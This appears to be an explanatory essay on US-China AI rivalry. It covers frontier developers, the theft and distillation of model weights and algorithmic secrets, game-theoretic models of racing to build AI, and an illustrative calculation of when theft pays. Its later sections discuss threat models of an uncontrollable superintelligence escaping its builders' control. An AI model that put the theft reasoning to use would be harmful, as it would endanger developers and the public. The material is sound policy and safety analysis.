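# Why states and firms develop or steal advanced AI, and how great-power rivalry shapes what they want it for

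## Who builds advanced AI, what can be taken, and what it can be used for

Advanced artificial intelligence today mostly means frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. A single general model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question. A handful of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build these models at enormous expense. A state or firm that wants such a model can build one, copy someone else's, or steal it. People disagree about why states and firms choose one route over another, and about what they want the technology for. The United States and China are today the main parties to great-power rivalry, the sustained competition for power and security between the strongest states. Each government bases its policy partly on a guess about what the other intends, so the disagreement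 has practical consequences.

### The companies and the governments around them

The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Many of the Chinese companies' models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Most of the top American models are closed, and customers pay to use them over the internet.

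American developers are ahead, but a lead, whether measured in capability or in months, can shrink or grow quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third on one benchmarking platform in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The gap in spending is wider. A China scholar at the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone (Chan, 2026).

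Governments mostly leave building advanced AI to companies, which they fund, buy from, regulate and sometimes spy on. The US government does a good deal of buying and regulating. According to *US AI arms race* (2026), a republished news item that draws on New York Times reporting, the US Air Force ordered large defence contractors in mid-July 2026 to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, and the Pentagon changed course about a month later. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes companies pitching safety ideas to the administration to keep getting federal contracts. The government also put export controls, which are legal limits on selling or providing technology abroad, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and lifted them after the company added safeguards (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot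 Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*). In a June 2026 order, it asked developers to voluntarily give it early access to their most capable models.

In China the state is also an investor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute (the chips and computing time needed to train and run models). That description should be read as an accuser's. Military ties are harder to judge. The Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, and The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) cites an American policy institute's analysis that DeepSeek is helping to modernise the Chinese army's healthcare system. Some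 of the alleged links are weak. CyberScoop, covering an earlier House investigation, noted that DeepSeek belongs to a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou, but that is roughly what one would expect of any promising startup in the city.

China has an authoritarian government, which citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections. A Chinese company has less room to refuse an official request than an American one, which can sue, lobby or wait for the next election. It would still be a mistake to treat company and state as a single actor in either country. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, warns that companies' motives may diverge from those of their home state. Chan's testimony gives an example from China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual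 work, while policymakers, as he reads them, care more about getting useful AI into factories and hospitals. Because private firms lead at the frontier, their commercial incentives also shape which capabilities appear and who gets them, a point that CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) makes about the United States.

### What an outsider can acquire

A government or company that does not want to develop everything itself can go after five kinds of asset:

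- Model weights yield a finished model that the new holder can run and modify at once.
- Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models well, yield the ability to build better models of one's own.
- Advanced chips yield the computing power to train and run models, whoever designed them.
- Staff bring the know-how that nobody wrote down, including which approaches failed.
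- Model outputs yield material for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and so lift a weaker model part of the way towards a stronger one.

Each of these can be done lawfully or unlawfully. Hiring a rival's engineer is ordinary business, but it becomes theft if the engineer brings the rival's files. Buying chips is legal unless an export control forbids it. Distillation is legitimate if the developer permits it, but otherwise disputed. Downloading an open-weight model is not theft, which is one reason to distinguish "copying" from "stealing".

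Weights and algorithmic secrets differ most in what the thief must already have. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, found that someone with stolen weights also needs only the model's architecture (the structure of the network before training), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model. At the time, RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are old now, but the gap between training and running costs explains why RAND calls weights the crown jewels.

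A training method is useful only to someone who can train models, but it can stay useful for longer than any single model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND paper (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. An adversary that obtained this method before its inventors published it would have gained no model, but could have made every later model of its own more usable. Improvements of this kind add up. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months.

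Secrets are also harder to protect than weights. Weights for a frontier model fill terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, while a good idea can fit into a few sentences. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. But whoever overhears it still needs compute, data and engineers to use it. Economists use the term "absorptive capacity" for the skills, equipment and organisation needed to use technology taken from others. This capacity affects whether theft is worthwhile, and it differs greatly between, for example, a large Chinese technology company and a small state with a good spy service.

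Chips and model outputs matter most to developers who already have the engineers. According to Chan, Chinese laboratories already have strong researchers and publish real innovations, but American export controls and scarcer capital leave them short of compute. He lists chip smuggling, renting computers overseas, distillation and more efficient models among the likely reasons they stay close behind. He thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

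### Four goals, and a sign of each

An actor with a capable model can use it for welfare, ideological, military or commercial goals, and usually for more than one.

Welfare goals aim to improve people's lives, for instance through better medicine or schooling. Chan's example is China's "AI Plus" initiative, which covers healthcare, drug discovery, education and government services as well as manufacturing. Funding is better evidence of these goals than an announcement, because announcing a programme takes little commitment.

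An ideological goal is to spread or protect a doctrine or a regime. Censorship reveals this goal through the questions a model refuses and those it answers only with the official line. CNAS judges that Chinese models follow the Communist Party's ideology more closely with every release. Official worries help explain the motive. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, warned in an article summarised by the Associated Press that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political and ideological security.

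Military goals concern armed or intelligence advantage, and the test for them is who the customer is. An air force buying software for weapons is a clear case. The Chinese army's use of DeepSeek in healthcare is less clear, because the customer is military but the purpose is presumably to treat patients.

Low prices and free models are evidence of commercial goals, namely profit and market share. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on its V4-Pro model permanent in 2026. This brought the price to about $0.87 per million output tokens, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30. The discount looks like an attempt to win customers. So does giving away model weights, but sources interpret that differently. The House Homeland Security Committee treats free Chinese models as a deliberate state strategy to make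 other countries dependent. Chan describes companies pushing for adoption with models that appeal to cost-conscious developers, and mentions that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Free weights could serve both a company's growth and a government's influence, and they also provide a welfare benefit when a clinic gets a model it could not otherwise afford.

### One coding model, four uses

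A single model can serve all of these goals, so the technology alone doesn't show what a state or firm wants it for. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for example, is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and in April 2026 the company limited access to approved security partners. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its free Firefox browser, which improves welfare by making everyone who uses Firefox safer. The same ability has commercial value for Anthropic, because companies will pay for a tool that finds holes before criminals do. R&D World reports that, across roughly 50 partners, Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws that nobody had known about and wrote working exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. These counts come from a programme that Anthropic runs, so the company has a stake in them. An intelligence agency could use Mythos's exploits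 to attack a foreign power grid.

The ideological use is hypothetical for Mythos but easy to foresee. A model that can write complex software can write software that finds and deletes forbidden posts, or that matches anonymous accounts to names. A different user could request such a censorship tool from the same weights used for the browser repair.

Hickey, writing while at OpenAI, argued in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that such breadth makes it easy to turn civilian models to military purposes, and therefore hard for one state to tell why another is developing them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If military work looks like civilian work from outside, a state can hide its military work behind civilian work, and rivals who know this will suspect even genuinely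 civilian projects. Inspecting a project closely enough to settle the matter would expose its owner's trade and military secrets.

In the single-author preprint *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) contends that commercial and state-grade systems diverge in design, with governments wanting closed, predictable, hardened systems and companies wanting broad, adaptable ones. That may well be true of a finished weapon. But Max also expects state programmes to pick up civilian advances through hiring, reverse-engineering and espionage, so even if he is right, an observer can learn little from a civilian model about where its methods will end up.

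### Why motives have to be inferred

An actor's stated goals, incentives and observed conduct may not match, so it helps to distinguish them. A stated goal is what the actor says it wants. An incentive is what it stands to gain or lose from a course of action. Observed conduct is what it does, such as whom it sells to and what it censors. In its charter, OpenAI promises AGI "that benefits all of humanity", which is a stated goal. Revenue and government contracts are incentives, and whom the company serves, and on what terms, is conduct.

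Stated goals alone cannot establish why states and firms want advanced AI, partly because the serious plans are secret. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not released, so outsiders cannot be sure how capable those models are. The House committees attached a classified annex to their report.

Public statements about advanced AI may also be tailored to their audience. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that companies have strong reasons to oversell what AGI will do, because it attracts investors. Governments have reasons to sound peaceful or formidable, depending on who is listening. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, claims that nations publicly cite economic and scientific leadership but privately see AGI as a military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons. He could be right, but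 he is campaigning against building AGI at all, and outsiders have to infer what governments privately think.

Accusers also have interests. OpenAI, whose February 2026 memo to a House committee is part of the case against Chinese distillation, competes with the companies accused. China denies the American claim that it extracts capabilities from American models. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified at the same April hearing as Chan, attributed the alleged thefts to "promises of fortune" and to a Communist Party desperate to take over American leadership. The first motive is commercial and the second is about power, and a list of theft methods cannot show which was at work.

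Careful observers disagree about what China's national AI programmes are for. Chan sees a government that wants AI throughout the economy and public services, with military and security uses alongside, while CNAS sees instruments of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. Chan's reading is better supported as an account of what Beijing's published programmes emphasise. CNAS has the stronger case about what the party could do with the models, but that doesn't establish what the party intends to do.

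One partial remedy is to give more weight to acts that would be hard to fake. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* calls these costly signals and warns that they vary in credibility and can confuse some of the people they are meant for. It also makes sense to compare different kinds of evidence, since each has its own blind spot. Formal models and games show what a rational actor would do under given assumptions, but not whether real leaders fit those assumptions. Political theory offers reasons why a regime or a rivalry might favour certain goals, without proving that it did so in a particular case. Historical cases have opened archives and known outcomes, though AI may not behave like past technologies. Court cases and disclosures can establish who took what, but only for thefts that were detected and made public. The 2026 dispute over distillation has produced details about methods and scale,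 but most of them come from the companies and officials making the accusation. Statistical studies can find patterns across many purchases or many censored answers without establishing the motive behind them. Official documents show what a government will publicly endorse and sometimes fund, which is less than everything it wants. Company conduct is the hardest to fake, yet a price cut or a defence contract usually fits more than one motive.

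## Formal models of competition to develop AI first

Game theory lets a researcher study how a motive would affect a race without knowing whether anyone has that motive. The researcher specifies the players, their options and how much they value each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because its AI works as intended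 with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. The leader picks a safety level s. The follower can accept defeat, in which case it expects s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times what the leader's success is worth to the follower. Or it can overtake by being more reckless. To get the higher score, it has to go below the leader's safety level by more than the whole gap, which leaves it just under s − Δ. Because its own success is worth 1, that is also what it can expect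 from winning. Recklessness pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader can't raise its safety level above Δ/e without tempting the follower to overtake. If Δ/e is above 1, the leader can take every precaution and still win. Its safety level is therefore 1 or Δ/e, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula and apply it to any number of teams by letting Δ be the gap between first and second place.

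Suppose the lead is 0.3. At full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. At e = 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower then has nothing to gain by overtaking, because accepting defeat is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and overtaking would require cutting its own safety level to 0.3, which is also worth 0.3. Once enmity falls to 0.3 or lower, the risk disappears. The lead matters as much as the enmity. If the follower halved the gap to 0.15, for example by stealing the leader's methods, the chance of disaster at e = 0.5 would rise from 40% to 70%.

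### Why enmity matters so much

If two teams would be equally careful, each gains s − s(1 − e) = se by winning instead of letting its rival win. At zero enmity, a team therefore gains nothing by winning, however valuable the technology is. In this model, the incentive to race comes from the difference in value to a team between a world where it has the AI and a world where somebody else does, and that difference depends on what each side expects the other to do with the AI.

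Enmity, e, reflects how much the rivals' goals clash. Two laboratories that both want AI to cure diseases should have a low e, because patients recover whoever finds the cure. Two companies chasing the same customers have an intermediate e, because the loser misses out on the profits but its staff and shareholders still get the cures. If two governments each expect the other to use AI to dominate militarily or to impose a doctrine, e is close to 1. These examples are only illustrations, since Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate e for any real pair of rivals. They also leave out values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's triumph.

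The e in Δ/e is the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so this makes no difference in their paper, but it could matter a lot in a real rivalry. If American developers are ahead, how cautious they can be depends on how badly Beijing expects to fare if they win. A leader that could credibly promise restraint after winning could therefore develop AI more safely now.

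### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or all teams know all capabilities. In the first, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), again capped at 1.

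Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that the best possible team's advantage over the worst is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
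| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous mainly because the second-place team tends to be closer to the leader. More surprisingly, information also adds to the danger. A follower that knows it is just behind has good reason to cut precautions to catch up, and the leader, knowing this, has to cut its own to stay ahead. Teams with no information can't tell whether cutting precautions would change who wins.

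Both patterns have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is moderate (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5, two teams), the chance of disaster is lower with full information (67%) than with private information (78%). When capability matters a great deal (μ = 5, e = 0.5) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

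The 2013 paper could describe total ignorance as close to the real situation, since researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to develop. Public rankings now show developers roughly where they stand, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide, apart from what companies and governments keep secret.

### When companies can choose whether to enter

Teams in this model get their capability by chance and don't choose whether to race. For a company, the main question is whether to spend billions on racing. The standard economic model of this decision is the all-pay contest, the purest form of "winner-takes-all". Every entrant pays for its effort, but only the winner gets a prize, and the losers can't recover what they spent.

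A simple version has two firms. If a firm invests x and its rival invests y, the firm's chance of winning is a·x/(b + x + y), where a is the best chance that its technology allows and b reflects how hard the problem is. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs k. On average, the firm at least breaks even as long as total investment by both firms is no more than a/k − b. Better technology or lower costs raise a firm's limit.

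What firms want affects how many of them race. If both firms want to win above all, and only insist on not losing money on average, the firm with the higher investment ceiling invests up to it. Its rival would then lose money by investing anything, so it stays out, and only one firm races even without a regulator stepping in. (Two firms with exactly equal ceilings can both race.) But if the stronger firm wants profit more than victory, it stops earlier, because the last units of spending add very little to its chance of winning. That can leave room for the weaker firm.

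The result depends on the loser getting nothing. If there is a second prize, such as a useful product that falls short of the breakthrough, both ceilings and total spending rise. This seems closer to the AI market, where Alibaba's Qwen can win Airbnb's business without being the best model. A government that covers a company's losses also raises that company's ceiling and lets it compete where an unsupported firm would give up.

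### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory. Its players copy whatever seems to be working for others and occasionally try something different, whereas players in the models so far calculate their best move. The simulated population has 100 developers, who race each other in pairs. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some follow them in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move.

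Precautions cost a developer 1 unit per round. Developers who skip them move faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example) but risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and an inspector may catch them and cancel their payoff for that round. Being ahead in a round pays 4 units and finishing the whole race pays 10,000, with developers who tie splitting the payoff.

If the race is short, the final prize far outweighs all other payoffs, and two thresholds determine the outcome. An unsafe developer moves v times as fast as a safe one but has a setback with probability p. Two unsafe developers therefore collect the prize v times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. One threshold is p = 1 − 1/v. Above it, v(1 − p) is below 1, and both developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe. At v = 1.5, this threshold is a setback risk of about 33%.

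Safe behaviour spreads through the population only at a much higher risk. A safe developer wins half the prize against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one. Summed across the two kinds of opponent, an unsafe developer therefore wins three times as much as a safe one, before accounting for speed and setbacks. This factor of three appears in the condition for safe behaviour to spread, p > 1 − 1/(3v), which gives a threshold of 78% in the example.

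Between 33% and 78%, developers face a dilemma, because they would be better off if all of them were careful but they drift towards carelessness. Han and colleagues think regulation is useful in this range. They argue that below it, safety rules would only hold back worthwhile progress. Above it, developers are careful anyway.

In a long race, the final prize is far off, so the payoff from each round matters more. At a setback risk of 60%, careful strategies replace the reckless one that dominated the short race. In some long races, developers are more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking in those cases.

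This last recommendation depends heavily on what counts as a "setback". In the main model, only the reckless developer loses. The paper reports that its results hold when the participants share the loss, but it measures welfare as the average benefit across developers. That measure would have to change to account for a disaster that killed people outside the race. The point about timing seems more robust. It implies that developers who believe the prize is close will behave as they would in a short race, even if it isn't.

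### Two countries and one decision

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, brought the problem down to two countries with two options each. A country can develop AGI at a baseline pace, or it can accelerate and pay less attention to risk. Exactly one of them gets there first. First place is worth A and second place B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. And if either of them accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers. (This c has nothing to do with capability in the earlier model.)

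Made-up numbers help here. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25.

| Payoff to a country | Both at baseline | Both accelerate | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost c = 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Shared cost c = 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

At a cost of 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival is cautious (7 versus 6) or accelerates (5 versus 3). Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although both would get 6 if they stayed cautious. At a cost of 3, a country does better by staying cautious if its rival is cautious (6 versus 5) and by accelerating if its rival accelerates (3 versus 1). This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

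The switch comes where (0.5 − x)(A − B) equals c. The left side is a country's gain from accelerating alone, calculated as the improvement in its odds times the gap between first and second place. In the example it is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Anything that narrows the gap, such as easy copying of the winner's model, makes a coordination game more likely. If second place were better than first, because followers learn from the leader's mistakes, countries would have no reason to accelerate.

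Abraham and colleagues assume that the full damage occurs as soon as one country accelerates, and that a second accelerator adds nothing. That assumption is why joining in is always the better choice once the rival has started. If two reckless countries instead caused twice the damage, both accelerating would yield 0 in the bottom row, while staying cautious alone would still yield 1, and caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. It is hard to say which version is more realistic. If the worry is a single runaway system, one reckless developer may be enough, but accidents and misuse should become more frequent as more developers cut corners.

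They also let the game run over many rounds, with AGI failing to arrive in any given round with probability p. Countries now earn something in the meantime. If both commit to a fixed pace, caution is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is what a country earns per round while both are cautious, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With the numbers from the top row, the bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, caution has to pay at least 0.11 more per round than lone acceleration. At a 50% chance it has to pay at least 1 more. As with Han and colleagues, a distant prize makes restraint easier.

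It is questionable whether caution brings a higher payoff than speed before AGI arrives, since whoever releases better products sooner usually gets the customers. But countries can also deter each other by threatening to accelerate in response. If any acceleration leads both to accelerate permanently, and AGI is far enough away, cooperation only requires that two cautious countries be better off than two reckless ones, which seems an easier condition to meet. The threat doesn't work if neither side can tell that the other has sped up, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

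### Whether a race for superintelligence defeats itself

All of these models leave open how large the prize is, and the strongest case for racing rests on the claim that it is enormous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the same year that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". If that is right, the argument goes, the United States can't let an authoritarian rival develop such AI first. Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to make the technology safe, as happens when Δ is large in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

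Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this argument's premises for the sake of discussion: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and mostly concerned with survival. They argue that the same premises make a race a terrible idea.

A race could start a war. Nuclear powers deter one another because each can retaliate, and an AI that gave one of them a decisive advantage would have to remove that ability from the others. An informed rival would see this coming and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman think a racing state could avoid this if its rival doesn't understand what is at stake, doesn't know how far the project has come, or expects to win. But if the rival doesn't understand the stakes, there is no race to win, and a project of that size is probably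 impossible to hide. A rival that expects to win must be very close, so the state has no comfortable lead that would give it time for safety work. If the state fails to protect its research from espionage, the rival can keep up by stealing it, but protecting the research gives the rival more reason to attack.

Losing control of the system is another danger. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a great power would also be able to defeat those of the country that built it. Its abilities would also have to improve extremely fast to produce a decisive advantage before others catch up, which would leave engineers little time to develop ways of controlling it.

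If the winner does keep control of the system, the few people running it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A project meant to protect liberal democracy could end it at home, especially because a race requires speed and secrecy, which leave the public little say.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the coordination game above. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose it thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Because mutual restraint is worth so much more than the other outcomes, a state can accept quite imperfect inspections. If mutual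 restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman say that whatever makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes it catastrophically dangerous. In the two-country model, this means that the prize, A, and the shared cost, c, rise together, whereas Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent. Katzke and Futerman's claim is plausible, but it isn't enough by itself to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The cost also has to exceed the gain from accelerating alone, and a huge prize raises that gain too. Someone who thinks control is a solvable engineering problem could accept that a decisive advantage is coming and still find the race worth running.

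Their example shows how this might happen. Suppose American leaders see a 10% risk of losing control of their system and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will go ahead. They will hold back if they put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, so a lot depends on whether each side can find out what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that they can, because a superintelligence project would need giant data centres that satellites can spot. But satellite images don't show what a data centre is being used to train, so the proposal runs into the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe raised about telling military projects from civilian ones. That seems to be its weakest part. Katzke and Futerman concede that the problem would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or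 manage with much less computing power.

### Three risks at once

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without needing every premise of the racing argument. A country that races may lose, trigger a war, or help create an AI that nobody controls. Older arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but the risk of losing control is new.

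They consider a deliberate attack on a rival's AI programme less likely than Katzke and Futerman do. Political leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They worry more about a crisis escalating out of control. AI capability is harder to measure than missiles are to count, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. Faster automated weapons would leave governments less time to think. Much of the world's advanced chip supply comes from Taiwan, and the dispute between Washington and Beijing over the island could already turn violent.

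Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's hope of using a lead to improve safety assumes that the American government would want to do so, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares much about safety. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is similarly optimistic, because its leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. That makes sense for a leader that places no value on an outcome that ends in disaster and has judged the odds correctly. A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated would keep the lead rather than use it for precautions.

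Some people doubt that the prize is so large. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and that others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. If these sceptics are right, finishing first is only modestly better than finishing second, so there is much less to race for. A race could still do harm, though, because governments act on how large they believe the prize is.

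### Can talk of a race start one?

Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and gain from a competitive policy. Some of the people promoting the story probably believe it. The danger is that China, even if it isn't racing now, may feel that it has to.

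The force of this objection depends on which model applies. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk makes no difference, because both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other. In a coordination game or a trust dilemma, expectations decide the outcome. If Chinese leaders hear every week that America is sprinting, they could come to think American restraint too unlikely to justify their own. Talk can also raise enmity. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote of turning military superiority into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman observe that such plans give Beijing and Moscow good reason to fear for their security. In the derivation above, the leader in the race is less careful when the follower is more frightened.

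The obvious reply is that the United States has a real rival. Chinese companies build models that come close to the best American ones, and they would keep doing so even if American officials stopped using the word "race". Anyone who takes seriously the 20% in Katzke and Futerman's example will want to keep developing AI, and will see advice to calm down as a gamble with national survival.

That reply shows convincingly that there is a competitor, which is enough to explain why an American government wants good AI of its own and worries about falling behind. The case for accelerating at the expense of safety also requires that the rival is after the same decisive prize and that whoever arrives first wins it. Katzke and Futerman note that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues, like Chan, see signs that China concentrates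 on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States may care more about building frontier models. China's own plans and budgets are the place to check this. If it is true, the two countries are competing hard for somewhat different things, and a model in which both race for one prize exaggerates how much either loses when the other does well.

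## Whether to steal AI or build it

Most governments and companies that want a frontier model can't afford to build one. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, treats only the United States and China as "producer states". Everyone else depends on those two to some degree, and can rent a model, download an open-weight one or try to steal one. China has its own developers, so theft would supplement their work and help China catch up faster.

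### When theft pays

A thief usually gains time. If it waits, it will probably get an equally good model later, by building one or by downloading an open-weight model that has caught up. The benefit of theft therefore lasts only for the months in between. The following condition is an illustration, not a published result. Theft pays if

p·a·v·g > c + q·R.

On the left, v is the monthly value of the capability to someone who can use all of it, and g is how many months the thief is behind. The share of that value the thief can use is a, which depends on its absorptive capacity, and p is the probability that the attempt succeeds. On the right, c is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of exposure and R is the resulting penalty, such as sanctions, criminal charges or retaliation. The thief incurs c and risks R even if the attempt fails.

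Suppose, using invented numbers, that v is 100, a is 0.5 and p is 0.3. Each month of delay the thief hopes to avoid then adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 to the expected benefit. Let the attempt cost 40, with a 50% chance of exposure and a penalty of 120, so the right side is 40 + 0.5 × 120 = 100. The expected benefit is 60 for a thief four months behind, who should not make the attempt, and 180 for one twelve months behind, who should. The break-even point is just under seven months.

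This calculation overstates the benefit of theft, because it counts the stolen model at full value until the day the thief would have caught up. In practice, the thief's own models keep improving, so the stolen one gives it a shrinking advantage. If that advantage falls steadily to zero, the expected benefit halves, to 30 at four months and 90 at twelve, and theft isn't worthwhile in either case.

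The condition also gives a rough guide to what defenders can do. Better security lowers p and raises c. Export controls on chips lower a, because a thief without chips can't run much of what it takes. Threats of sanctions raise R. Publishing good open-weight models would also reduce the incentive to steal, because it lowers g. But a leader that pulls further ahead raises g, which makes it a better target.

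### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on g compares closed models with open-weight ones. This comparison also roughly tracks the US-China gap, because the strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight ones, such as GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, are Chinese.

*Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of around three months. For models released since January 2026, the average lag was four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability, or 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the cyber capabilities of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier.

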